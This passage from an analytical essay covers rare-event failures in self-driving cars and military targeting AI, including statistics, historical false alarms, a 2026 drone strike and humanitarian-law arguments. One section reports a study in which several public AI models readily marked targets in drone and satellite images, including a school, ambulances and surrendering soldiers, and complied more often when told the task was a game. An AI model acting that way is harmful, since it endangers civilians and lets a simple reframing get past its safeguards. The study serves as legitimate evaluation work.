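and the estimate from *n* runs is

failure probability ≈ (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ) / *n*

where *f* is 1 for a run that ends in failure and 0 for any other run.

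For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car hits 1% of those who do. The true chance of a collision is one in a million per encounter, so a tester would need 50 million random runs to see about 50 collisions. If pedestrians in the simulator step out half the time instead, 10,000 runs will include about 5,000 who do and 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

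50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct answer, about as precise as the one from random testing, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Researchers have reported similar gains for simulated traffic. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, studied another car cutting into the lane ahead and reported a speed-up of around 10,000 times over random sampling. Their scenario had only two main variables, the other car's speed and the gap it left, and the car under test followed a simple formula for keeping its distance. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used only safety-critical moments to train the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations, and tested a real automated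 car on a track among simulated traffic.

More complicated scenes are harder because the weights multiply. If each independent variable increases the variance of the estimate by 10%, ten variables multiply it by about 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by about 14,000. Liu and Feng note that most earlier methods therefore handled only short scenes with few moving objects. Feng later tried to overcome this limit.

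Importance sampling, like random scene generation, can't reveal a danger that the scenario model leaves out. Suppose the simulator predicts one collision per million encounters but contains no kangaroos, which cause one more per million in reality. The true rate is then two per million, and further runs will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to that rate. An error in *p* also distorts the estimate. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester believes, the estimate will be half the true rate.

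To test perception, the scenario model also has to include what the sensors would record. A simulator that gives the driving software every object's exact position can test whether the car brakes in time, but not whether the camera detector classifies a kangaroo as background.

### What the safety standard can require

ISO 21448, or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but can't detect a chain. Under the standard, developers should test known hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting where it operates.

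Developers can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about, so the standard requires them to search for unknown scenarios, for example through long road tests, randomised simulation and analysis of past incidents. Under the standard, developers also set a criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, such as a distance to drive, to show that the system meets the criterion. They can calculate the target with the rule of three. If a developer decides that new hazardous scenarios should turn up less than once every 10 million miles, the fleet needs to drive about 30 million miles without finding one. The same doubts about software updates and new cities would apply to that result.

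The standard can therefore require developers to look for unknown hazards, justify their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system after release. It can't require a complete list of hazards, because nobody could check that the list was complete. It doesn't set one acceptable failure rate for every vehicle, and it is legally binding only if a law or contract makes it so. A developer could follow the standard and still release a car with 100,000 unknown causes of failure, if good evidence showed that their combined risk was low enough.

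Monitoring after release also depends on someone noticing the failure. If a car narrowly misses a wallaby that its software never detected, the trip will look ordinary in the log, and the scenario will remain unknown.

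## Why military systems have fewer examples and more surprises

Waymo built its safety record over hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets. Armed forces can't build a similar record for a weapon, because they fight rarely, often in new places, and against people who want the weapon to fail. Rare events are hard even for a robotaxi, which has five advantages that most military systems lack.

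| Condition | Driverless taxi | Military system in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Routine data | Nearly 4 million miles a week for Waymo | Exercises, surveillance footage and occasional combat |
| Surroundings | Mapped streets that mostly change slowly | Ground that shelling, weather and troops can change within hours |
| Behaviour | Traffic law and habit make most movements predictable | Soldiers, and civilians in danger, may do almost anything |
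| Feedback | Passengers, police and other drivers notice many mistakes | Often nobody can inspect the scene, and results stay secret |
| Other people's aims | Nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash | Opponents want the system to make mistakes |

Armed forces may have a great many images of one type, such as overhead views from satellites and drones, and very few of any other. The blogger benvanroo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, puts the training data for one set of US military image models at four million or more labelled objects. If that is right, it exceeds the 2.5 million in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, points out that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian missiles.

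Secrecy makes the gaps harder to fill. ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data* quotes a study from NATO's cyber defence centre predicting that many military systems will learn from simulations because real data are scarce and highly classified. Developers simulating a foreign vehicle can include only what they know about it. If they have never measured how warm its engine gets, they have to guess how it would appear on a heat camera.

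The correct label on a battlefield can depend on what a person is doing. A soldier who surrenders wears the same uniform as a minute earlier, but the laws of war now forbid an attack. Surrender is a rare scenario in which familiar objects require the opposite of the usual response, like the construction worker holding a stop sign.

Poor feedback hides the mistakes that engineers need to learn from. Suppose a recognition system makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 uses, but its operators find out about only four. The recorded error rate is 0.2% instead of 1%, and the engineers have no reason to look for the causes of the other 16.

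### Failures that are certain but unknown

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes that an autonomous system's sensor data must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data that developers used to build and test the system. Smoke can make the data incomplete, and a faulty distance measurement makes them inaccurate. The long-tail problem is a lack of alignment. Even when a camera records a sharp, accurate picture, the software may misread the scene if it is nothing like the training data.

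Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates this with a robot whose developers trained its camera in desert glare, and which misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. It also describes a real demonstration from October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company boasted that its targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video showed the algorithm marking a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

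Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will happen without knowing what they will be. In a press release from UNIDIR (2021), he described the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Soldiers can watch for a mistake that tests have revealed, such as a camera mistaking trees for people. But if a heat sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and no test has included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor, as Popular Science explains.

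Failures can be both inevitable and unforeseeable, just as a fleet operator can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many new kinds of object its cars will meet, but not what they will be. Inevitable failures can still be rare, and a system that failed once in a million uses would also fit Holland Michel's description. A robotaxi company can estimate the failure rate from its logs, as long as its cars stay on similar roads. An army's records from the last war are a poor basis for that estimate because the next war may have different terrain, weather and equipment, so the army may not know how often its systems will fail or in what ways.

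Ordinary software also has unforeseen faults, so Holland Michel's claim that autonomous systems are unique in failing this way seems too strong. Such faults are harder to find in learned perception because engineers can't read through a list of rules and spot the wrong one.

### Grass, rocks and ditches

On a road, driving software can treat almost anything solid that rises above the surface as an obstacle, so a car can avoid a kangaroo without identifying it. A military ground vehicle may have to leave the road, and if it followed the same rule in open country, it would stop at the first patch of tall grass. If it ignored the rule, it might hit a rock hidden in the grass. Its software therefore has to judge whether whatever is ahead would give way.

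Lidar can help distinguish grass from rock because some laser pulses pass between the blades. Suppose 40% of pulses get through a clump of grass and none get through a rock. The chance that the grass stops all ten of ten pulses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so ten pulses would usually be enough to tell the two apart. A rock standing in grass is harder to identify, because some pulses stop at the grass and others at the rock behind it, much as they would in a deeper clump of grass. Cameras can add colour and texture, but the software learns what those mean from examples, and it may have few examples of rocks half covered by grass.

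Ditches cause the opposite problem, since there may be nothing for the laser to hit. If a lidar sits 2 m above flat ground and its rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring rows land roughly 1.6 m apart at a distance of about 30 m. A ditch one metre wide can lie between them without affecting any return. At 15 m the rows are only 0.4 m apart, so at least two of them will reach into the ditch.

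Whether the vehicle can detect the ditch in time therefore depends on its speed. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² on loose ground, it needs about 29 m to stop from 30 mph but less than 15 m from 20 mph. At the lower speed, the vehicle stops sooner and the sensor has a better view of the ground it must stop on. Missing returns may also indicate a ditch, although water, dark surfaces and ground hidden behind a rise can cause them too.

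DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made speed a central measure in RACER, its programme for autonomous off-road driving. In the first experiment, in the California desert in 2022, teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles each and reached just under 20 mph. By late 2023, uncrewed vehicles in Texas had driven more than 150 miles, in runs of up to ten miles and at up to 30 mph.

That is real progress in a difficult setting, but the distances are tiny compared with a robotaxi fleet's. By the rule of three, even 150 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once every 50 miles. The totals also don't separate grass, rocks and ditches, so a vehicle could do well overall and still have trouble with one of them.

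### Noticing that the world has changed

Another DARPA programme, SAIL-ON, began in 2019 and studied novelty directly. Its teams built AI agents for games and small simulated worlds, including Monopoly, a game like Angry Birds, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Partway through a series of games, evaluators changed something, such as the rules or the objects, without telling the agents' developers beforehand what would change. They measured how soon an agent detected the change, how well it performed afterwards, and how often it reported a change that had not happened.

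One of these agents, Hydra, predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two keep differing, it searches for a small adjustment to its model of the world that would explain the difference. In 2023 Mohan and colleagues reported that Hydra could adapt to some changes after only a few games, faster than agents that had to relearn by trial and error. It could not fully adapt to a change that none of its possible adjustments could explain.

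Checking predictions against events is a promising way to catch a false assumption. It might have caught the error in judging the hopping kangaroo's distance, since no animal moves towards a car at 50 metres per second. But the games allowed repeated attempts and gave a correct score after each one, and a soldier or a weapon may get neither. In most of the games, the agents also received a list of objects and positions instead of camera images, so the results are weak evidence about whether such checks help a system notice an unfamiliar object.

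### Opponents make rare cases common

Kangaroos don't choose to cross the road where a car's software is weakest, but an opponent who discovers a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

Suppose a recognition system makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary situations and 60% of situations of one unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up one in 1,000 situations during testing, the overall error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60% ≈ 1.06%

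The weakness barely affects the result. If an opponent then makes half of all situations the unusual kind, the error rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%

An opponent can deliberately create situations that a military system handles badly. The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate and importance sampling would all give misleading answers in this case, because they assume that how often a situation occurs doesn't depend on how badly the system handles it. Fixing a weakness may help only for a while, since it gives the opponent a reason to look for another.

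Opponents can also create inputs that would hardly ever occur by accident. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which neural networks gave absurd labels to slightly altered images that would not have fooled a person. It also warns that an opponent could corrupt the data from which a system learns. Laboratory experiments don't establish how often such attacks would work in the field, where the opponent needs access, time and some knowledge of the system. Civilian cars are vulnerable too, but few people have a reason to attack them.

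Ordinary camouflage is a better-documented problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate and doesn't come from a controlled test, but manufacturers have little reason to understate their products' performance.

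### How accurate is target recognition?

The best-known military example comes from an experimental US Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One, the software first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, while its confidence was 90%.

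Someone relying on 100 of those answers would have expected about 90 to be right, but only about 25 would have been. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for checking would have missed most of the errors. Closed-set classifiers are prone to this kind of failure.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the result doesn't show how much the angle mattered, though people often cite it as an effect of angle. Simpson didn't say how many images the test used. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although the original account describes a test of an experimental program. Simpson blamed the training data and said the result was no reason to give up on AI for finding targets.

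In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, with snow the best-known example, according to Air Force Times' account of the report.

Snow could cause errors for two reasons. It may cover part of a vehicle, which makes the image hard for anyone to interpret, or the vehicle may be plainly visible but look unlike those in the training data. More snowy training examples would help much more with the second problem. The analysts' score in snow would help separate the two, but the published comparison gives only their overall score. A single accuracy figure also combines missed objects with wrong labels, which have very different consequences in a targeting system.

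These figures also don't measure how well analysts perform when they use Maven, as the Pentagon intends them to. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the whole arrangement, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of decisions. A model with a good benchmark score may do much worse when a team has to process thousands of its outputs under pressure, or better if analysts catch most of its mistakes.

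The 2021 and 2024 figures are now old, and newer ones are scarce. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), the engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings attributes the lack of evidence to armed forces' reluctance to share information about performance problems.

### General-purpose models and a school in Minab

Some recent public results concern models that developers did not design for targeting. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, describes asking AI models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. It found that the models usually complied and often marked civilians.

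The researchers used both real and artificial images. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in the artificial battlefield scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. Another test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school that a US missile hit in February 2026 stands beside a military compound. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the images, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall that had separated the two for years.

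The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives in the area, and in a separate set of trials they told it the images came from a game. The table shows the share of responses that marked the school, as reported in Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study.

| Model | Plain request | Told it was a game |
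|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

OpenAI's three models never marked the school under the original task description, while the others did. When the description changed, those three marked it in roughly a third of responses, so recognising the school can't fully explain why they hadn't marked it before. They may have been less likely to mark any target under the original description. In the drone tests, GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of responses to plain requests and 92% when told the task was a game.

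A model's willingness to comply can also change a great deal between versions. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked something in 6% of its satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, while the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Training on when to comply could cause changes this large without changing how well a model interprets images. Vals AI links the increase in Anthropic's models to the company's revised guidelines for their behaviour.

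The models may have marked the school so often because of its surroundings, since a building beside a military compound often belongs to it. The test doesn't establish this. The researchers counted any box that covered the school, so one large box around the whole area would count even if the model had not singled out that building. All the trials used one location, so they give no estimate of how often models would mark schools elsewhere.

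In another experiment, the researchers showed models the apparent results of their reports, including people lying motionless after simulated strikes. This immediate visual feedback did not reliably change what the models did. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round and Claude Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, but five other models completed more than 30 rounds, according to Albeu.

The study measured whether models agreed to select targets, not whether their selections were correct or how they would perform in a military system. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, notes that the researchers did not include legal checks or human oversight and had no access to versions made for governments. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the uses tested were against the company's rules and that today's most advanced systems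 aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The results are good evidence that the public versions had weak safeguards, but they don't measure the accuracy of the systems that armed forces use.

### What Cummings takes from self-driving cars

Since military data are so hard to obtain, Cummings uses the crash record of self-driving cars to anticipate how weapons might fail. She divides the crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

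- About 50% involved a possible false detection, in which the car braked for something that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind.
- About 33% followed an unexpected action by someone else, as in the Cruise crash.
- About 10% involved an object that the car failed to detect.
- About 7% came from a bad plan based on correct detections.

Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only the last two groups, which account for 17% of the crashes. The other problems appeared when the cars drove on real streets. She concludes that an armed force that tests AI weapons only in simulation may not discover their worst faults until it uses the weapons. She recommends physical test ranges that several countries could share.

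The 50% figure is uncertain, because a car that was hit from behind while braking hard had not necessarily detected something imaginary. Cummings says that about 30% of human drivers' crashes are also of this kind. The figures are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often these failures happened per mile, and they predate most of Waymo's driving. Cummings also notes that researchers had long known that cars can detect obstacles that don't exist, so the possibility of false detections, at least, was not a surprise.

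Her main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Dust, glare and vibration on a test range affect the sensors whether or not anyone thought to simulate them. But a range can't reproduce everything. For example, volunteers acting as civilians may not move like frightened people if they know they are safe.

Cummings says that most AI in weapons still follows hand-written rules, so the comparison with learned driving software applies best to the systems that armed forces are now developing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes growing numbers of deployed weapon and command systems that use frontier AI, and proposes treating them as a separate category. Both accounts can be true if such systems are spreading but are still a small share of the total.

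Cummings is especially critical of plans to put generative AI in weapons, partly because the technology is poor at spatial reasoning. One of her examples is GPT-4, which is now old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very low on giving coordinates in the nuReasoning test, which suggests that the weakness has not disappeared.

She also points out that remote operators help self-driving cars, whereas some weapons move too fast for a person to supervise. A robotaxi that can't interpret a scene can often stop and wait for an operator's answer, which a missile in flight can't do. A drone watching from a distance, however, may have plenty of time to wait.

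### The case that military tasks can be easier

Many military tasks are much narrower than driving through a city. A ship's defensive gun may need to recognise only fast objects approaching the ship, and far out at sea there may be no bystanders. Speed and direction rule out most other objects, so the system doesn't need thousands of examples of each kind of bird and boat. Amoroso and colleagues are wary of autonomous weapons but write that purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as the US Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, are not considered problematic.

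Fewer bystanders also make the same detector more trustworthy. Suppose software flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In a desert where half of the vehicles are military, about 95% of its flags are correct:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

In a town where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, fewer than 2% of the system's flags are correct. Halving the rate of false flags would raise that share only to about 3.5%. So where commanders use a system can matter far more than a moderate improvement in its software.

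Narrow tasks can make mistakes easier to notice too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, a US Air Force general, says that operators of such systems still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. They can spot mistakes most easily when they have another source of information. If they can see only the software's output, a wrong answer may look reasonable.

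AI could also prevent some human mistakes. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that it may reduce misidentification, and describes systems designed to pause an attack when they detect civilians passing through or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Such a system could save lives even if it missed some civilians, as long as operators didn't become less careful because of it. But it would have the same difficulty with rare cases as any other detector, so it might not pause for an unfamiliar vehicle carrying refugees.

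Matviyuk's experience supports part of this case. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives where the targets aren't camouflaged, but his company still has an operator make the final decision. Buildings are also easier to find than hidden vehicles because they stay in one place, but an accurate outline doesn't show whether a building is now a school.

A narrow task can also become broader than its designers intended. When a ship moves from the open ocean into a busy strait, its defensive system has to operate among airliners, fishing boats and coastal traffic. The threats on the system's list may be the same, but there are many more things it could mistake for them.

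## When a weapon or warning system meets something unexpected

Warning and air-defence systems made this kind of mistake long before they used machine learning. In three well-known cases, two from the Cold War and one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system applied hand-written rules to something its engineers hadn't allowed for.

### The rising Moon and sunlit clouds

On 5 October 1960, the computers for a US warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack, by most accounts with 99.9% certainty. The radar had been in service for only a few days. Its beam had reflected off the Moon, which was rising over Norway, and the system treated the echoes as missiles.

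A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The calculated distance is wrong if the echo belongs to an earlier pulse. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 37 milliseconds and matches each echo to the latest pulse. That works for anything within about 5,500 km. An echo from the Moon takes 2.56 seconds to return, by which time the radar has sent another 69 pulses, so the Moon appears to be about 1,700 km away. These figures are illustrative and may not match the equipment at Thule, but its designers had not programmed the system to reject echoes from so far away. Like the rule that an animal's feet are on the ground, the assumption that each echo came from the latest pulse held for everything the designers expected the system to detect.

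At the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day very unlikely, and the officers did not treat the warning as real.

The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm on 26 September 1983. Its new satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines against the dark space beyond the Earth's edge. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not planned for, and the computers signalled one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new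 system.

Petrov's reasoning can be written as a calculation. Suppose that, when an alarm sounds, a real attack is 100 times less likely than a fault. Suppose also that only 1% of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. The odds of a real attack are then

1/100 × 0.01/0.5 = 1/5,000

The satellite computers could not make this adjustment because they had no information about how a war would probably start. Petrov could, though he later said he had been far from certain.

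### Patriot and friendly aircraft

In 2003, crews operating Patriot, a US system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, had less time and did not catch the system's errors. They could approve each launch or let the computer fire automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

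A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had also trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

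On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war, which had few enemy missiles and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, friendly aircraft could have come into view millions of times. Two fatal errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. But Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so friendly aircraft were two of its eleven targets, or 18%. A buyer who saw only the one-in-a-million rate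 would have thought the system very safe.

Failure on rare events is therefore older than machine learning, and going back to hand-written rules would not remove it. Such rules are easier to correct, though, because people can read them. The British investigators could read Patriot's criteria and identify the ones that were too broad.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

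In August, the New York Times reported that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then chosen the exact target, most likely propane tanks. That would be a significant change from what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, which both armies routinely use and in which an operator chooses a target and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the final seconds. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India (2026).

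The physical evidence supports some parts of this account better than others.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | No operator was steering by radio | The drones could have followed a fixed route |
| Cameras and small Nvidia computers in recovered drones | Drones of this type could analyse images on board | Whether the drone that killed had identical equipment |
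| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by sight | Whether it also chose a target |
| Code listing types of object to attack | The software could choose a target | What it chose on 6 July |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antenna proves little by itself, so the code is the most important evidence. But the accounts differ about where the code came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials attributed the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while the two computers that journalists photographed came from drones that had failed to explode. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions computers from both this attack and intact test drones. If investigators read only the computers from other drones, they inferred what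 software the Zaporizhzhia drone ran from its similarity to those drones.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would be true if the findings were confirmed. Her claim covers only civilians killed by Russian drones. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

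The miss does not prove that the software misrecognised anything. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building. It may have identified the propane tanks correctly and steered straight towards them with a wall in the way. It may also have aimed at something on the building by mistake or suffered a mechanical fault, and a drone with a human pilot could have hit the same wall.

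Correct recognition would not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military target, for example if it supplies an army. If the developers trained the software to attack propane tanks wherever it found them, people made the most important decision about civilians before the drone took off. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Such a simulation could teach the software what a propane tank looks like but nothing about who uses the petrol station.

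Local defenders now try to create inputs that the software has not encountered. They have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have also installed about 240 miles of anti-drone netting across the area. There is no public evidence of how well the sheeting works. It might cause a drone to abort its attack, but it might also divert the drone to something else nearby.

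### From rare failures to a legal argument

Many critics believe that failures on rare events mean no one can lawfully leave the choice of target to a machine. They argue that the law requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, but civilians in a war often behave in unusual ways, which training data cover poorly. They add that the software cannot detect when it has misclassified them.

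International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

But these duties fall on people, and the law does not require the weapon itself to make the distinction. An artillery shell cannot recognise a civilian, yet a commander can use it lawfully after checking the target. On this view, a commander could also use an autonomous weapon lawfully by checking the area and limiting what the weapon may attack. The United States argued in a 2019 working paper for the United Nations talks that autonomous functions could help armed forces follow the law.

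The comparison with artillery fails if the commander does not know what the weapon will hit. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, or when and where the weapon will strike. As Outlook India notes, civilians may enter the area after the launch, or a person's status may change before the strike, such as when a soldier surrenders.

The law also allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, so a weapon that fails once in a million attacks would not be unlawful for that reason alone. The argument also depends on the failures being too frequent or the commander having no adequate way to limit them. Whether either is true is an empirical question, and armed forces publish very little evidence that could answer it, as the record of target recognition shows.

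### Unusual civilians, and places without any

The second premise is strongest in towns. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers interpret such a scene from its context and from people's behaviour, and that software can't.

More training examples should help software recognise rare sights, such as a man on crutches or a family pushing its belongings in a pram. The crouching child is harder because the same posture fits several explanations, and more pictures would not show which one is true. A soldier may find out by watching for ten minutes, and software might do so by tracking what the child does next. According to Ramos, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and others believe that more data and computing power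 will close such gaps. Ramos disagrees, and he is probably right about the hard cases, but his claim that software only computes and cannot judge does not establish how often the software would be wrong.

The main objection to this premise is that some attacks happen where there are no civilians. Ramos himself accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean.

The area has to stay empty until the attack is over, so the length of the weapon's search matters a great deal. If civilians enter an area at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one enters during *t* hours is

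1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

Suppose a civilian vehicle crosses a stretch of desert once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches for half an hour has about a 5% chance of sharing the area with one, and a weapon that searches for a full day has a 91% chance. These figures assume that the commander knows the rate, and refugees can change it within an hour. Even so, limits on time and place can reduce the risk without any improvement in the software.

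The objection is therefore a reason against a total ban, but it does little to justify attacks in cities and would not have justified one on a petrol station beside an apartment building.

### Doubt, and human error under fire

The third premise matters because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most countries have. To follow this rule automatically, software would need to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The experimental Air Force program whose confidence far exceeded its accuracy would rarely have done so.

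Developers could set a much stricter threshold for unfamiliar objects in an attacking drone than in a car. A car cannot brake for every slightly unfamiliar object, but a drone searching for targets can pass up half of them and still be useful. A strict threshold works for objects that look unfamiliar to the software, but it would not prevent an attack on a civilian who closely resembles a combatant in the training data. It also suits air defence badly, because holding fire against a real missile can kill the people the crew is protecting.

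Soldiers don't always know when they are wrong either. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that "every input I had pointed in the same direction", and the same can be true when software is confidently wrong.

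He writes that software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but that a person should still decide. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for more autonomy than this. He reasons that a robot has no need to protect itself and feels neither fear nor anger, so it could hold fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which argues for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, cites Arkin's work but concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

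Comparing soldiers with software requires error rates for unusual cases as well as an overall average, and one soldier's error provides neither. Suppose a force encounters 1,000 civilians, ten of whom behave in an unusual way because they are, for example, wounded, disabled or very young. Soldiers misjudge 2% of the ordinary civilians and 10% of the unusual ones, or about 21 people. Software misjudges 0.5% of the ordinary civilians and 60% of the unusual ones, or about 11 people. The software makes about half as many errors overall, but it misjudges six of the ten unusual civilians, while soldiers misjudge one. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the software, but someone who thinks each group is owed the same protection might not, and better data would not remove that disagreement.

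On the present evidence, the argument is strong against autonomous attacks on people in populated areas, where unusual behaviour is common and commanders cannot check the surroundings for long. It is much weaker against a weapon that attacks only ships or missiles and operates for a short time in an area with no civilian traffic. The 2003 shootdowns show that the area must also be free of friendly aircraft.

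### The US directive and the Red Cross position

US policy permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it. The directive aims to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The causes it lists include human error, software mistakes, broken communications and enemy interference.

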